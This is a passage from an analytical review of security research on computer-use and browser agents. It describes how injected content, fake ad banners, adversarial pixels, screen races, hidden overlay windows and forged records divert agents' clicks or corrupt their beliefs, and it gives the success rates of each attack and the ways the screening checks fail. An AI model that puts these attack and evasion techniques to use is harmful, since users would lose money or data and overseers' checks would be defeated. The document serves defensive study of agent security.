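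The routine that makes blind planning workable also gives attackers more points to attack. The average OSWorld plan has about 24 branches that depend on a quarantined model's output, compared with about two in an AgentDojo plan.

Data-flow attacks can also succeed without changing the branch. Choudhary and colleagues asked the agent to upvote a post on a simulated forum. Content they had planted on the page made the vision model return the coordinates of a different post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs, and the agent followed the intended branch each time.

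To measure the problem more widely, Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to drug doses. They ran 74 attacks against both an ordinary agent, where 67 succeeded, and Foerster and colleagues' blind planner, where 65 did. The results show that a fixed plan gives almost no protection against attacks that exploit data the plan has to use. The researchers designed the attacks to do this, so the rates don't show how often attacks in general would succeed.

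Seip and colleagues, by contrast, recorded no successful attacks on the blind planner. Some of their attacks replaced a value the task needed, such as an email address, with a similar one. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, the agent did neither what the user wanted nor what the attacker wanted in 81.2 per cent of those tasks, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that it is secure. The results on simpler tasks, such as commenting on a post, are better evidence, because the agent completed 61 to 74 per cent of them, depending on the planner, and never carried out the injected command.

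### Two checks that failed

Foerster and colleagues tried to detect false cues by consulting a second source of evidence. In their first check, they gave another model the page's underlying structure (the DOM) and asked it whether the proposed click made sense. In a standard Google image advertisement, the DOM labels the area "Advertisement", which reveals that the banner is fake. But some advertisements let the buyer supply the code as well as the picture, so an attacker can replace that label with one for a cookie banner.

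The second check also showed the screenshot to a model from a different company, along with the first model's answer and the planner's request. People can easily see that the fake banner is inside an advertisement, but the model often could not. The DOM check flagged the image advertisement in six of ten runs, and the second model flagged the more advanced version in five of ten.

Making the checks stricter would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work. Each check already stopped the agent in three of eight harmless browser tasks, nearly always because it misclassified a real cookie banner as fake. The second check also greatly increased token use. The blind planner alone used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent, and with both checks it used 6.57 times as many.

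Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a more technical attack that needed no fake banner. They changed the pixels of an advertisement on drugs.com to make UI-TARS, which had been instructed to find the natural products database, select a link to a particular drug and generate an explanation that the drug was a natural product. The link was genuine, so the DOM contained nothing suspicious, and the explanation matched the request. The advertisement looked like random noise to the second model. The attack required access to the inner workings of UI-TARS and was demonstrated on one page, so it shows that the check can fail but not how often.

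Both checks are like comparing two sensors that the same attacker can reach. An advertiser controls part of the screenshot and sometimes part of the DOM, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A narrower request to the vision model can help more. When a plan specified a button, the image-advertisement attack failed because the advertiser could not add a real button to the page.

### What a fixed plan still prevents

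Control-flow integrity does make serious harm more difficult. If the user asks for a weather forecast, the plan contains no step for sending money, and no false banner can add one. Foerster and colleagues sort attacks by what the plan must already contain:

| Attacker's goal | What the attack needs |
|---|---|
| Open a malicious website | One false answer about a common element, such as a cookie banner |
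| Make the task fail | One false answer that leads to a dead end |
| Steal money | A plan that already includes a payment, and at least two consistent false answers, such as the recipient's field and the confirm button |
| Steal data | A plan that already reads private data and sends something, with false answers at both steps |
| Take an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible |

The last row assumes the planner and interpreter work correctly and the attacker cannot reach them. It also covers only the agent's actions, so a malicious website the agent opens might still exploit a flaw in the browser.

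Well-trained models can resist many injected commands without a fixed plan. Seip and colleagues tried ten difficult attacks on Anthropic's commercial computer-use service. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both emails from an impostor. A fixed plan may therefore prevent few additional attacks on the best models. But ten tests cannot show that every attack will fail, whereas a fixed plan stops injected text from adding new actions, however persuasive the text is.

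A user or a program can also inspect a written plan before the agent starts. Few users would read 213 lines of code with 40 branches, but a program can list every action in the plan and look for forbidden ones. It still can't tell what a click will do, because the plan may describe the click as "accept cookies" when the button does something else.

### Limits for each branch

COBRA checks the message that the browser sends to a website after a click. Unlike the click, this message usually identifies the operation, such as approving a loan, and includes details like the amount. Before the agent sees any outside content, the planner specifies which websites, operations and values each branch may use. COBRA then blocks any message outside those limits. If a branch allows only a $420 payment to the paper supplier, clicking a misleading button cannot send $490 or pay someone else.

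None of the attacks in Zingrillo and colleagues' own benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97 per cent of the earlier system's success on tasks without attacks. COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks. However, its limits depend on how well the planner interprets the request. When the researchers checked 30 sets of limits against their own, 28 were right, one was too strict and one was too loose.

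COBRA also needs a list of the operations each website offers, which few websites publish. Without one, it can restrict which websites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In one test, all 14 attacks that misused an approved website succeeded without a list, and none succeeded with one. The researchers wrote a program that drafts the lists by exploring a website. Its drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 browser tasks.

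These limits restrict what a wrong branch can do, but COBRA does not check whether the condition that selected the branch was true. If the paper never arrived, a false "delivered" on the screen can still lead to an allowed $420 payment. When permission for an action depends on something only an untrusted screen could show, the planner is supposed to ask the user in advance.

A small experiment shows how much COBRA relies on the user. In 11 tasks, the request left out an important value, such as a delivery address, and COBRA asked for it. When a simulated user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 harmless versions. When the user instead told it to use the address on file, it completed none and stopped safely every time.

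### Showing the planner part of the screen

Much of a screen is outside an attacker's control. A shop's own menus and field labels are usually safe to read even if its customer reviews are not. Choudhary and colleagues therefore let the planner see the screen with third-party content covered. The planner chooses one action at a time, so it can react to an unexpected page.

Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The planner writes a short program that specifies where the review is and allows its text to go only into that field. If the review contains an instruction to change the product's title instead, the agent copies the instruction as text. Another model finds the field using the covered screenshot, so a misleading advertisement cannot divert the click.

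This agent, Secure-CUA, completed 53.55 per cent of the WebArena tasks, close to the unprotected agent's 55.12 per cent, but took about three times as long. The result suggests that hiding the whole screen reduces task completion far more than hiding only the outside content, even allowing for the blind agent's older planner. The main tests contained no attacks, so the security argument depends on the design and on the assumption that the system covers everything an attacker controls.

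Choudhary and colleagues hand-wrote the rules for what to cover. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar system. Its planner can ask about covered content but receives only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, unless the user approves a text answer. Seip and colleagues object that even a yes or no can make an agent take the wrong branch.

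Seip and colleagues also tested whether language models could decide what to cover. Using the masking system's approach, the models left 37 to 44 per cent of the outside text on web pages visible. Their own system, SA-CUA, covers all of a page's content at first, then uncovers only what its rules identify as trustworthy. It left no free-form outside text visible, but it hid 56 to 77 per cent of the trustworthy elements on web pages. SA-CUA completed 31 to 39 per cent of the 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with 8 per cent for the blind planner and 58 per cent for an agent that could see everything.

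## How can a correct click land on the wrong thing?

An agent can read a trustworthy screen correctly, choose the right button and still click something else, as it did when the payment form refreshed before the click on "Pay". The failure was in binding the click to the button, so covering the untrusted parts of the screen would not have helped. Programmers faced the same problem in file systems long before computer-use agents existed, and some of their remedies also apply to screens.

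### From file names to buttons

Suppose a program with administrator rights saves a file for an ordinary user. It checks that the user may write to "report", then opens "report" and writes to it. After the check but before the program opens the file, the user replaces "report" with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct, and the program writes to the name it checked, but that name now leads to the password file.

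In their study of browser agents, Jiang and colleagues describe two fixes from operating systems. The program can open the file first and use the resulting handle for every later step. A handle stays attached to one file even if somebody changes the names, much like the capabilities Hardy proposed. Or the operating system can check and act in a single operation, so nothing can change in between.

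Neither fix is readily available for a click on a screen. Coordinates are an even weaker reference than a file name, because the click goes to whatever is at that spot. Several websites and applications can also draw on the same screen, and none of them can stop the others from changing it.

### Clickjacking

Attackers exploited this in people before they exploited it in agents. In clickjacking, one website tricks a person into clicking a button that belongs to another. For example, a page might place an invisible Facebook "Like" button on top of an offer of a free iPad. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, distinguished three things that a browser has to protect:

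- Target display integrity means that the person can fully see the button and its surroundings. An attacker could cover the payee and the amount on a payment form but leave the genuine "Pay" button visible.
- Pointer integrity means that the cursor on the screen shows where the click will land. An attacker could hide the real cursor and draw a false one elsewhere.
- Temporal integrity means that the person has had time to understand what is under the cursor. An attacker could swap one button for another just before an expected click.

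The researchers tested their attacks and a defence on 2,064 people recruited online. An attack that revealed who was visiting a website worked 98 per cent of the time, one that exposed private data and emails worked 47 per cent of the time, and one that used a false cursor to switch on a webcam worked 43 per cent of the time. In the defence, a website marks its sensitive buttons, and the browser accepts a click on them only if all three conditions hold. The check added at most 30 milliseconds to a click.

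Agents face the same three problems in a different form. Covering the payee misleads an agent much as it misleads a person, which is a failure of perception. An agent usually doesn't need a visible cursor, but its coordinates can still be wrong because of a scaling error. Developers often shrink a screenshot before sending it to the model, then have to scale the model's coordinates back up. If a screen 3,840 pixels wide becomes an image 1,280 pixels wide, the developer must multiply every coordinate by three. Forgetting to do so sends a click meant for (900, 600) to (300, 200). Shrinking also makes small targets harder to hit. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a checkbox 16 pixels wide on that screen is only about 5 pixels wide in the smaller image.

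Agents do worst on timing. People typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a visual change, according to Huang and colleagues, so a careful person who sees a button move can often stop before clicking. An agent that works from single screenshots may take several seconds to choose its click, and it can't see any changes to the screen during that time.

### Ten agents on changing pages

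Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they built and on five real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. Every page changed between the agent's observation and its action. As in the earlier formal condition, a change counted only if it gave the agent's action a different target.

| What changed | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
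| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the agent's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The seven agents that failed on layout failed in all 14 tests. They clicked by coordinates, so whatever object moved to those coordinates received the click. The other three referred to elements in the page's underlying structure. If the intended link moved, their click followed it, and if the link disappeared, the click usually failed instead of hitting something else. Reading the page's structure is not enough if the agent still clicks by coordinates, as Midscene did. It failed along with the agents that used screenshots.

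Element references did nothing for the ticket. The "Buy" button was the same element in the same place, and only the price had changed.

The last two rows of the table include some fairly mild failures. When a website rejects an expired password, the agent can't log in, but it hasn't done anything dangerous. In two of the tests on real websites, the agent only had to report a current share or Bitcoin price, and it failed if its answer was a few seconds old. Buying a ticket above the user's limit is much more serious. An attacker who owned the ticket website could also display a false price from the start, so the race matters most on honest websites whose prices change, or on pages that an attacker only partly controls.

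### A second look before the click

Jiang and colleagues then added their check to one of the ten agents, OpenAI's sample application. While the model is choosing an action, software in the browser records any element that appears, disappears or changes size, along with changes to text and to attributes that affect how a button works. It ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. Just before the click, the software checks this record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the click and alerts the user.

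Each of the 14 tests consisted of ten runs and counted as a failure if even one went wrong. Without the check, the agent failed all 14. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no difference, because the model still chose its action from an old screenshot. With the check, the agent failed none, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle.

About 0.13 seconds still separated the check from the click. Suppose that the agent's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and that the unprotected interval lasts w seconds. An attacker has to schedule the change in advance, and it must fall after the check but before the click. If w is shorter than b − a, the best possible chance of success is

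w / (b − a)

The agent took roughly 10 to 15 seconds, a 5-second range, so this comes to 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent. In practice, the attack succeeded twice in 1,000 trials when the researchers always scheduled the change at 13 seconds, and three times in 1,000 when they chose the moment at random. The risk for one purchase is small, but if thousands of agents visit the page, the attacker could still expect some to click the wrong thing.

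The larger problem may be that the software cancels clicks unnecessarily. Many pages refresh their advertisements every few seconds, and the software stops at any recorded change. On a page with a live share price, an agent that thinks for ten seconds might never get to click. Jiang and colleagues show that the check stops wrong clicks. They acknowledge that harmless updates will also cause unnecessary pauses, but they didn't measure how often.

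### A window raised after the screenshot

Software that monitors a web page cannot detect a window that another program places on top of the browser. Xu (2026) studied this problem on a desktop computer in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. On ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 6.51 seconds passed between the screenshot and the action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

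In one test, the agent accurately observed an ordinary checkout page and soundly reasoned that it should click "Place Order". After the screenshot but before the click, a window that the attacker had kept hidden appeared over the button. All 45 of Claude's clicks landed on that window, and the agent consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

Xu also tried a full-screen false warning and an invisible layer inside the web page that sent the order form to the attacker. The table shows how often each attack diverted clicks made by three models, and how well a check just before the click worked.

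| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus | Clicks the check stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning covers the screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | All but one |
| Hidden window covers the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% | All |
| Invisible layer covers the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% | About 2% |

Qwen avoided the hidden window in every run by luck. Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen aimed slightly lower, missing it by 5 to 20 pixels. The 45 runs with Claude all used the same page and button, and only the words on the attacker's window differed. They show that the attack is reliable in that setting, but they don't give a success rate for desktop work in general.

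Xu's check takes a new screenshot immediately before the click and compares it with the old one. It compares a small square around the target separately from the rest of the screen, and also compares the lists of open windows. The square was essential for detecting the hidden window, which changed little else on the screen. A small banner in a corner showed up only in the comparison of the rest of the screen. The check took less than a tenth of a second.

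The invisible layer changed no pixels, so a second screenshot could not reveal it. The check stopped a few clicks only by accident, because of unrelated flickering in the browser. Xu suggests also comparing the page's underlying structure, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues already monitor. To protect against both kinds of change, a computer-use agent would have to watch both the page and the desktop.

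The evidence is again weakest on false alarms. Xu saw none in 30 harmless trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. The check also cancels a click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably. This suits a quiet desktop, but a small video playing in a corner could constantly exceed that limit.

Xu's attacker is much more powerful than the one in Jiang and colleagues' browser study, which assumes only that the agent visits a page the attacker controls. Xu assumes that the attacker can already run programs in the user's session, for example through a malicious application or browser extension. Such a program can often read the user's files or press buttons itself, so diverting the agent's click may add little to what the attacker could already do. The 45 diverted clicks are therefore better evidence that an agent misses what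 changes between screenshots than that attackers have a new way to break into computers.

### When nothing on the screen has changed

A click can also hit the wrong object on a screen that stays perfectly still. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat this as the same kind of failure as a race. In their definition, a visual confused deputy is an agent that uses its authority on one element of the screen while the model believes it is acting on another. They give three causes:

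1. The model sees a genuine screenshot but gives coordinates for the wrong element. This is a grounding error.
2. Compromised software alters the screenshot before the model receives it.
3. The screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

The click can be identical in all three cases, but the repairs differ. In a grounding error, the coordinates pointed to the wrong button from the start. Nothing changed while the agent was thinking, so a second screenshot would match the first, and Jiang and colleagues' condition isn't met. Binding has still failed, because the action doesn't apply to the object the agent selected. An altered screenshot is a failure of perception integrity, and only the third cause is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

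To demonstrate the second cause, the researchers built a dashboard for a security team and swapped the images of two buttons in a screenshot, so that "Acknowledge Alert" appeared where the real screen had "Admin: Reset Credentials". When they clicked that spot, the real dashboard opened the dialog for resetting credentials. They clicked it themselves, without using a language model, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a model would choose that click.

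The attack requires control of the agent's runtime, the program that takes screenshots and performs clicks. An attacker with that control could click the administrator's button without involving the model. The one advantage of deceiving the model is that the records look innocent, because they contain a picture of a harmless button and the model's request to click there.

### A guard outside the agent

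Liu and colleagues propose a guard that checks each click before it takes effect. One channel crops a small picture around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and forbidden buttons. The other compares the model's written explanation with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. The guard blocks the click if the forbidden or dangerous examples are the closer match in either channel. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor.

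The researchers tested the guard on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, each with one correct click and three simulated misses. The best way of combining the channels caught 87.4 per cent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 per cent of the correct ones. Blocking the remaining correct clicks would be a problem in long tasks. If the guard's mistakes were independent, an agent that made 20 correct clicks in a row would have only about a 9 per cent chance of avoiding a false stop.

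In another test, dangerous and safe actions used identical grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". The picture channel caught none of the ten dangerous actions, and the explanation channel caught all ten. But the explanations for the dangerous actions stated the harm openly, as in "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent that has mistaken one button for another will describe the harmless action it believes it is taking. In two of the researchers' dashboard tests, the model's explanation described routine work while its click was on the administrator's button. The explanation channel passed both clicks, and only the picture channel stopped them.

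The picture channel mostly recognises buttons that look dangerous, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of 13 scenarios adapted from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark. The guard blocked all seven harmful clicks, but the agent had missed its intended target in only one of them, clicking "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The guard blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous. It also blocked two of the six safe clicks, including a legitimate "Send".

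Whether the guard can block the click depends on where it gets its screenshot. Liu and colleagues write that it "receives the screenshot", but they don't specify whether it captures that screenshot itself. If it receives the copy that the attacker altered, the crop around the click shows "Acknowledge Alert", a permitted button, and the guard allows the click. If it takes its own screenshot directly from the display, the crop shows "Admin: Reset Credentials" and the guard can block the click.

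In their demonstration, the guard blocked the administrator's button, so it must have received or captured a genuine screenshot. The researchers claim only partial protection against altered screenshots, and they point out that an audit would expose the swap only if it also stored the authentic screen. Defense against this attack therefore depends on independent capture. A guard with its own screenshot could also compare it with the one the model received, which would reveal a swapped button without a list of dangerous buttons. To catch a race as well, the guard would need to take its screenshot just before the click.

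### How often do agents misclick?

Liu and colleagues argue that an attack like theirs would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes because, they say, 56.7 per cent of computer-use agents' actions already miss their target. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which measures how many tasks an agent completes and doesn't report a rate of missed clicks. The figure is almost certainly the share of tasks that the benchmark's best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed to complete, since it completed 43.3 per cent with up to 50 steps.

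An agent can click accurately and still fail a task because it misunderstood the request or ran out of steps. It can also miss a button, notice, try again and succeed. The 56.7 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how common grounding errors are, and it doesn't support the claim that an attack would go unnoticed among them.

The other scores Liu and colleagues cite to argue that better models won't solve the problem are also out of date. Their figures are 42.5 per cent on OSWorld for UI-TARS-72B and 72.4 per cent for people. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, and the leading agent had reached 90.2 per cent, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Longer tasks remain difficult. Epoch AI reports that even frontier models score low on OSWorld 2.0, which counts each of its 108 workflows as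 complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

These are also task scores, so they don't measure the current rate of misclicks, but they do suggest that grounding errors have become less of an obstacle. Better aim doesn't prevent races, because a model that aims perfectly at an old screenshot will still hit whatever has replaced its target. Precision even hurt in one of Xu's results, where the hidden window worked against Claude every time because Claude's aim was so consistent.

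### Comparing the remedies

Suppose an agent is about to pay for a $40 order. The table shows what each remedy would do if the button moved, the total rose to $60, or the agent aimed at the wrong button.

| Remedy | Button moves | Total rises | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element reference | Click follows the button | No protection | Prevents near misses |
| Second look before the click | Cancels the click, except in the last moment | Cancels the click if the page shows the new total | No protection |
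| Conditional payment | Blocks a wrong payment | Blocks the payment | Blocks a wrong payment |
| Continuous observation | Shortens the gap | Shortens the gap | No protection |
| Approval on a trusted display | A person can refuse | A person can refuse if the total is current | A person can refuse |

An element reference is a web page's closest equivalent to an open file handle, and an agent that has one has little reason to click by coordinates. But many desktop programs give an agent only pixels. The reference also identifies a button but doesn't fix what the button does, so an agent could not tell from it that a page had changed where a form is sent.

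Checking the screen after a click takes less work than checking before it, but the damage may already be done. In its current guide to computer use, OpenAI advises developers to check the screen after a short group of actions and to verify the actual outcome. This is enough for a search filter that the agent can reset, but with a payment, the user would only learn that the money had gone to the wrong place. Grouping actions also makes the later ones riskier. Anthropic warns that if the first action in a batch misses, the rest run on "stale assumptions", and recommends batches only for actions that don't depend on one another's visible results.

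The strongest remedy is to send the condition along with the action. For example, the agent asks the system to pay only if the total is still $40, rather than ordering a click on "Pay". The system checks the condition at the moment of execution, acts only if it is true, and lets nothing change between the check and the action. Databases have long worked this way, accepting an update only if a record's version number is still the one the program read.

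An agent can approximate this today. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate computers by writing short programs. Such a program can reread the total and, if it hasn't changed, click a few milliseconds later without waiting for the model to respond. Jiang and colleagues propose new browser features to close the remaining gap. A browser could briefly freeze a small part of the page while the agent clicks, or it could accept each action with a fingerprint of the content it depends on and refuse the action if the fingerprint no longer matches.

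Even a browser can only compare what is on the page. If the shop's server has raised the price but the page hasn't refreshed, the old total passes the test. So the server that takes the order should also test the condition, and so should the bank if the shop might be dishonest. AP2, a payment protocol that ties permission to a fingerprint of the purchase, works this way.

Someone also has to choose which details the condition checks. "Pay only if the total is still $40" allows the payment even if the delivery address has changed. A condition that checks the whole page would cancel the payment whenever an advertisement refreshed. The condition should check only the payee, the amount, the goods and the address.

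Conditions are harder to write for actions with no obvious details to check. A click that opens a menu, for example, has no total or payee, and few websites would build a special request for it. An element reference and a second look are probably good enough for these actions, since most of the resulting mistakes are easy to undo.

An agent that watched the screen continuously could notice a pop-up that appeared while it was choosing a click. This would help with pages that change in general, but a click could still land on the wrong thing, because a model that needs five seconds to interpret a change cannot stop a click due in one. A simple monitor reacts faster but can't distinguish a new price from a new advertisement. The two could work together, with the monitor holding the click while the model determines whether the change matters.

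OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend that a person confirm purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. That person needs a screen that accurately shows what they are approving, which Bybit's signers did not have. In clickjacking, an attacker who can cover part of the confirmation or move it under the cursor can get an approval the person did not mean to give. Huang and colleagues point out that a person who double-clicks can accidentally approve a simple confirmation prompt, because the second click can land on it. A short delay before the button becomes active helps, although many users find it annoying.

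A better design, which Huang and colleagues discuss, is a button that the operating system draws and protects. An application can display it, but only a genuine click by the user grants the permission. Their tests of the false cursor show that the pointer also needs protection, which the button's designers had not considered. For an agent's payment, the display should take the payee and the amount from the payment request itself, not from the page the agent was using. If that page is false and the display copies it, the person may approve a payment that differs from the one they see.

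Asking a person also makes the time gap longer, because a model chooses a click in seconds but somebody in a meeting may take an hour to approve it. The approval should therefore carry the same condition as the payment. If the person approves $40 and the total has risen to $60 by then, the payment should fail, and the agent should ask again with the new total.

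## How far can an agent verify what it is told?

An agent can make a payment conditional on the total still being $40, which protects against a late price change but doesn't confirm that the goods arrived. It usually learns such facts from records and messages that other people wrote. It can often check who wrote a message and whether that person was entitled to make the claim. Checking whether the claim is true is harder because it requires evidence from outside the message.

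### A restaurant that rates itself

Suppose a user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The platform rates Honest Bowl at 4.5 and Attacker Noodles at 3.9, while each restaurant writes its own tags, which are short descriptions of its food. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, compares two ways Attacker Noodles could abuse its tags.

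A restaurant could write a command telling the agent to ignore the other restaurants. An action reviewer is a second language model that checks each proposed action against the user's request. It can detect that the command came from the restaurant and block the order.

Attacker Noodles could also write that its platform rating is now 4.9. If the agent believes this, it orders from Attacker Noodles. The reviewer approves the order because the request was for the highest-rated restaurant and this one appears to have a rating of 4.9. This is state corruption, and a check on the order doesn't catch it because the order is consistent with what the agent believes.

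People who use such an app learn from experience that the platform sets the ratings and the restaurants write the tags. An agent receives both as text in a single response, often with nothing to indicate who wrote which part.

### The two tests in PIPES

PIPES stands for Provenance-Informed, Prior-Enforced Screening. It examines a tool's response before the agent reads it, using a language model to apply two tests to each part:

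- **Is this the kind of information that belongs here?** A tag may describe a restaurant's food, but not its platform rating.
- **May this source make the claim?** A less authoritative source may not contradict or override a more authoritative one. On the subject of platform ratings, the platform outranks the restaurant.

The false 4.9 fails both tests. PIPES doesn't reject text merely because an outsider wrote it, so the restaurant can still tag a dish as mild.

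For records with fixed fields, people can write the rules in advance. Ordinary code checks numbers and other values in closed formats, which then serve as trusted values for comparison. Kariyappa and colleagues expect developers to publish such rules with their tools, but for the experiments, the researchers had to write the missing rules from documentation and a few ordinary responses.

Fixed rules are of little use for emails and web pages, which can be about almost anything, so PIPES checks them against the agent's reason for opening them. If the agent is looking in an inbox for a login code from GitHub, a website where programmers store software, PIPES checks that the email contains a login code and that GitHub sent it. The mail program supplies an authenticated sender address, so an email can't pass just by using GitHub's name in its text.

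When a part fails, PIPES can delete it, add a warning, block the whole response or ask a person. The researchers tested deletion.

### Ten tries against each defence

The evaluation used 195 attacks across six sets of tasks. In each attack, another language model controlled one field or passage and had up to ten attempts to make the agent do something specific. After each failure, it could read the agent's and the defence's reasoning, then rewrite its text. Against PIPES, it could also read any rules for the field.

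The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the agent was Gemma 4, a Google model:

| Tasks | Attacks | No defence | Action review | PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food delivery | 69 | 84.1% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| In-store services | 38 | 94.7% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Travel booking | 28 | 89.3% | 50.0% | 7.1% |
| Online shopping | 20 | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GitHub | 20 | 85.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Daily life | 20 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

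On average across the six sets, PIPES reduced the attack success rate from 84.7 to 2.3 per cent. Four of the 195 attacks succeeded. The agent's average score on its legitimate tasks was 92.5 per cent with PIPES and 90.6 per cent without it.

Action review let through 29 to 50 per cent of attacks on the delivery, in-store and travel tasks, where the tools return structured records. It let through at most 5 per cent on the other three sets of tasks, which mostly involve emails, files and web pages.

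The choice of attacks probably explains much of this difference. For the structured records, Kariyappa and colleagues preferred goals that differed as little as possible from what the agent would have done otherwise, such as changing a quantity, date or address. A reviewer has little reason to object to an order for three meals instead of two if the records seem to support it. The other three sets came with their own attack goals, and the reviewer evidently recognised most of them as unauthorised.

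Action review also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks the agent completed from 19 to 14 out of 20 in both the shopping and GitHub sets. With PIPES, the agent completed all 20 in each set.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was much harder to deceive. Its average attack success rate fell from 21.6 per cent without a defence to 1.1 per cent with PIPES, while its task score rose from 84.0 to 86.5 per cent. On the structured records, action review reduced attack success rates only modestly, from between 33 and 39 per cent to between 20 and 32 per cent. A better model combined with a reviewer therefore still fell well short of PIPES on these attacks.

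The attacker was persistent but not especially strong, since it was Gemma 4 itself. It also controlled only one part of one response. An attacker who could alter several fields might make them support one another.

### A lie that breaks no rule

PIPES tests whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. Suppose the restaurant Attacker Noodles tags a very spicy dish as mild. Tags are the proper place for that information, the restaurant is the proper source, and the platform has no record of its own of how spicy the dish is. The false tag passes both tests, and a user who wanted mild noodles gets the wrong meal.

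Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For the structured records, they discarded any attack that an ordinary, permitted value in the field could have justified, which excludes attacks like the false "mild" tag. The low attack success rates on these records therefore measure protection against sources that overstep their role, and give almost no evidence about protection against sources that lie while staying within it.

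PIPES can also remove a true claim. If the platform had raised the restaurant's rating to 4.9 but had not yet updated its listing, the restaurant couldn't announce the change in its tags.

PIPES would help the company that pays for paper guard against some false delivery claims. A supplier might write on its invoice that the warehouse has confirmed delivery. PIPES should remove that note because the supplier has no authority to speak for the warehouse. But if a warehouse clerk falsely enters "delivered", the entry passes because the clerk is authorized to fill in that field.

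PIPES is more flexible than labels that treat everything from outside the company as untrusted. It could accept a genuine email from the courier, who is a proper source for news of a delivery, and reject one from someone impersonating the courier. But it would also accept a delivery confirmation from the courier's real account even if the driver had left the paper at the wrong building.

### When the true and false cases look the same

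Better screening can't solve this problem if the agent has no evidence that distinguishes the truth from the lie. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a theorem about this case.

Consider two possible states of the world. In the legitimate state, the paper has arrived and the agent should pay. In the attack state, the paper never came and the agent should not pay, but a forger has produced exactly the same messages and records. The agent's observations include everything available to it when it decides: its memory, the conversation so far, the responses from its tools and the results of any checks. If all of this is identical in the two states, the agent must pay with the same probability, p, in both. Therefore

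P(agent executes the attack) + P(agent blocks the legitimate action) = p + (1 − p) = 1

Suppose forged and genuine deliveries produce the same evidence, and the agent pays with probability p = 0.3 when it sees that evidence. It will pay for about 30 of every 100 forged deliveries and refuse to pay for about 70 of every 100 genuine ones. The company could make the agent more suspicious and reduce p to 0.05, but then it would refuse to pay for about 95 of every 100 genuine deliveries. An agent that always makes the same decision from the same evidence has a p of either 1 or 0, so it either pays for every such forged delivery or refuses to pay for every such genuine one.

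A more intelligent agent would face the same limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses p. The argument is similar to the earlier one about false sensors, in which two explanations fitted the same readings equally well.

The equation adds two error rates from different situations, so it doesn't mean that the agent is wrong half the time. If forgeries are very rare, an agent that always pays will nearly always be right. The costs matter too. Suppose that paying for a missing delivery loses $420, that delaying a genuine payment costs $5, and that a fraction f of these identical-looking cases are forged. The expected cost per case is

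420fp + 5(1 − f)(1 − p)

This is linear in p, so choosing at random is never cheaper than the better of always paying and always refusing. The break-even point is f = 5/425, or about 1.2 per cent, and below that the company should pay. But forgers who discover that the agent always pays have good reason to send more forgeries, so the company can't rely on f staying low.

The theorem is also conditional on the existence of an indistinguishable pair of states, which depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. It assumes that someone has already settled which action is right in each state. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that indistinguishable pairs will become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent endless plausible circumstances and any verification method covers only some of them. This prediction is reasonable, but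 the "always" in the paper's title goes further than the proof.

One trustworthy check is enough to remove the ambiguity for a particular decision. Suppose an employee counts the boxes in the stockroom and the forger can't influence the count. The agent now has different evidence when the paper is there than when it isn't, so it can pay in the first case and refuse in the second, which brings both error rates to zero.

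The more accurate an imperfect check is, the more it helps. If the count is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the delivery arrived, an agent that follows it pays for 5 per cent of the missing deliveries and refuses 5 per cent of the genuine ones. These two error rates add up to 10 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without the count. If the count is no better than a coin toss, they still add up to 100 per cent.

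### A forged message from the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily an attacker can invent a convincing context. Their target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user's request, such as to summarise the inbox, did not authorise the assistant to send anything, but the attacker tried to make it send a reply.

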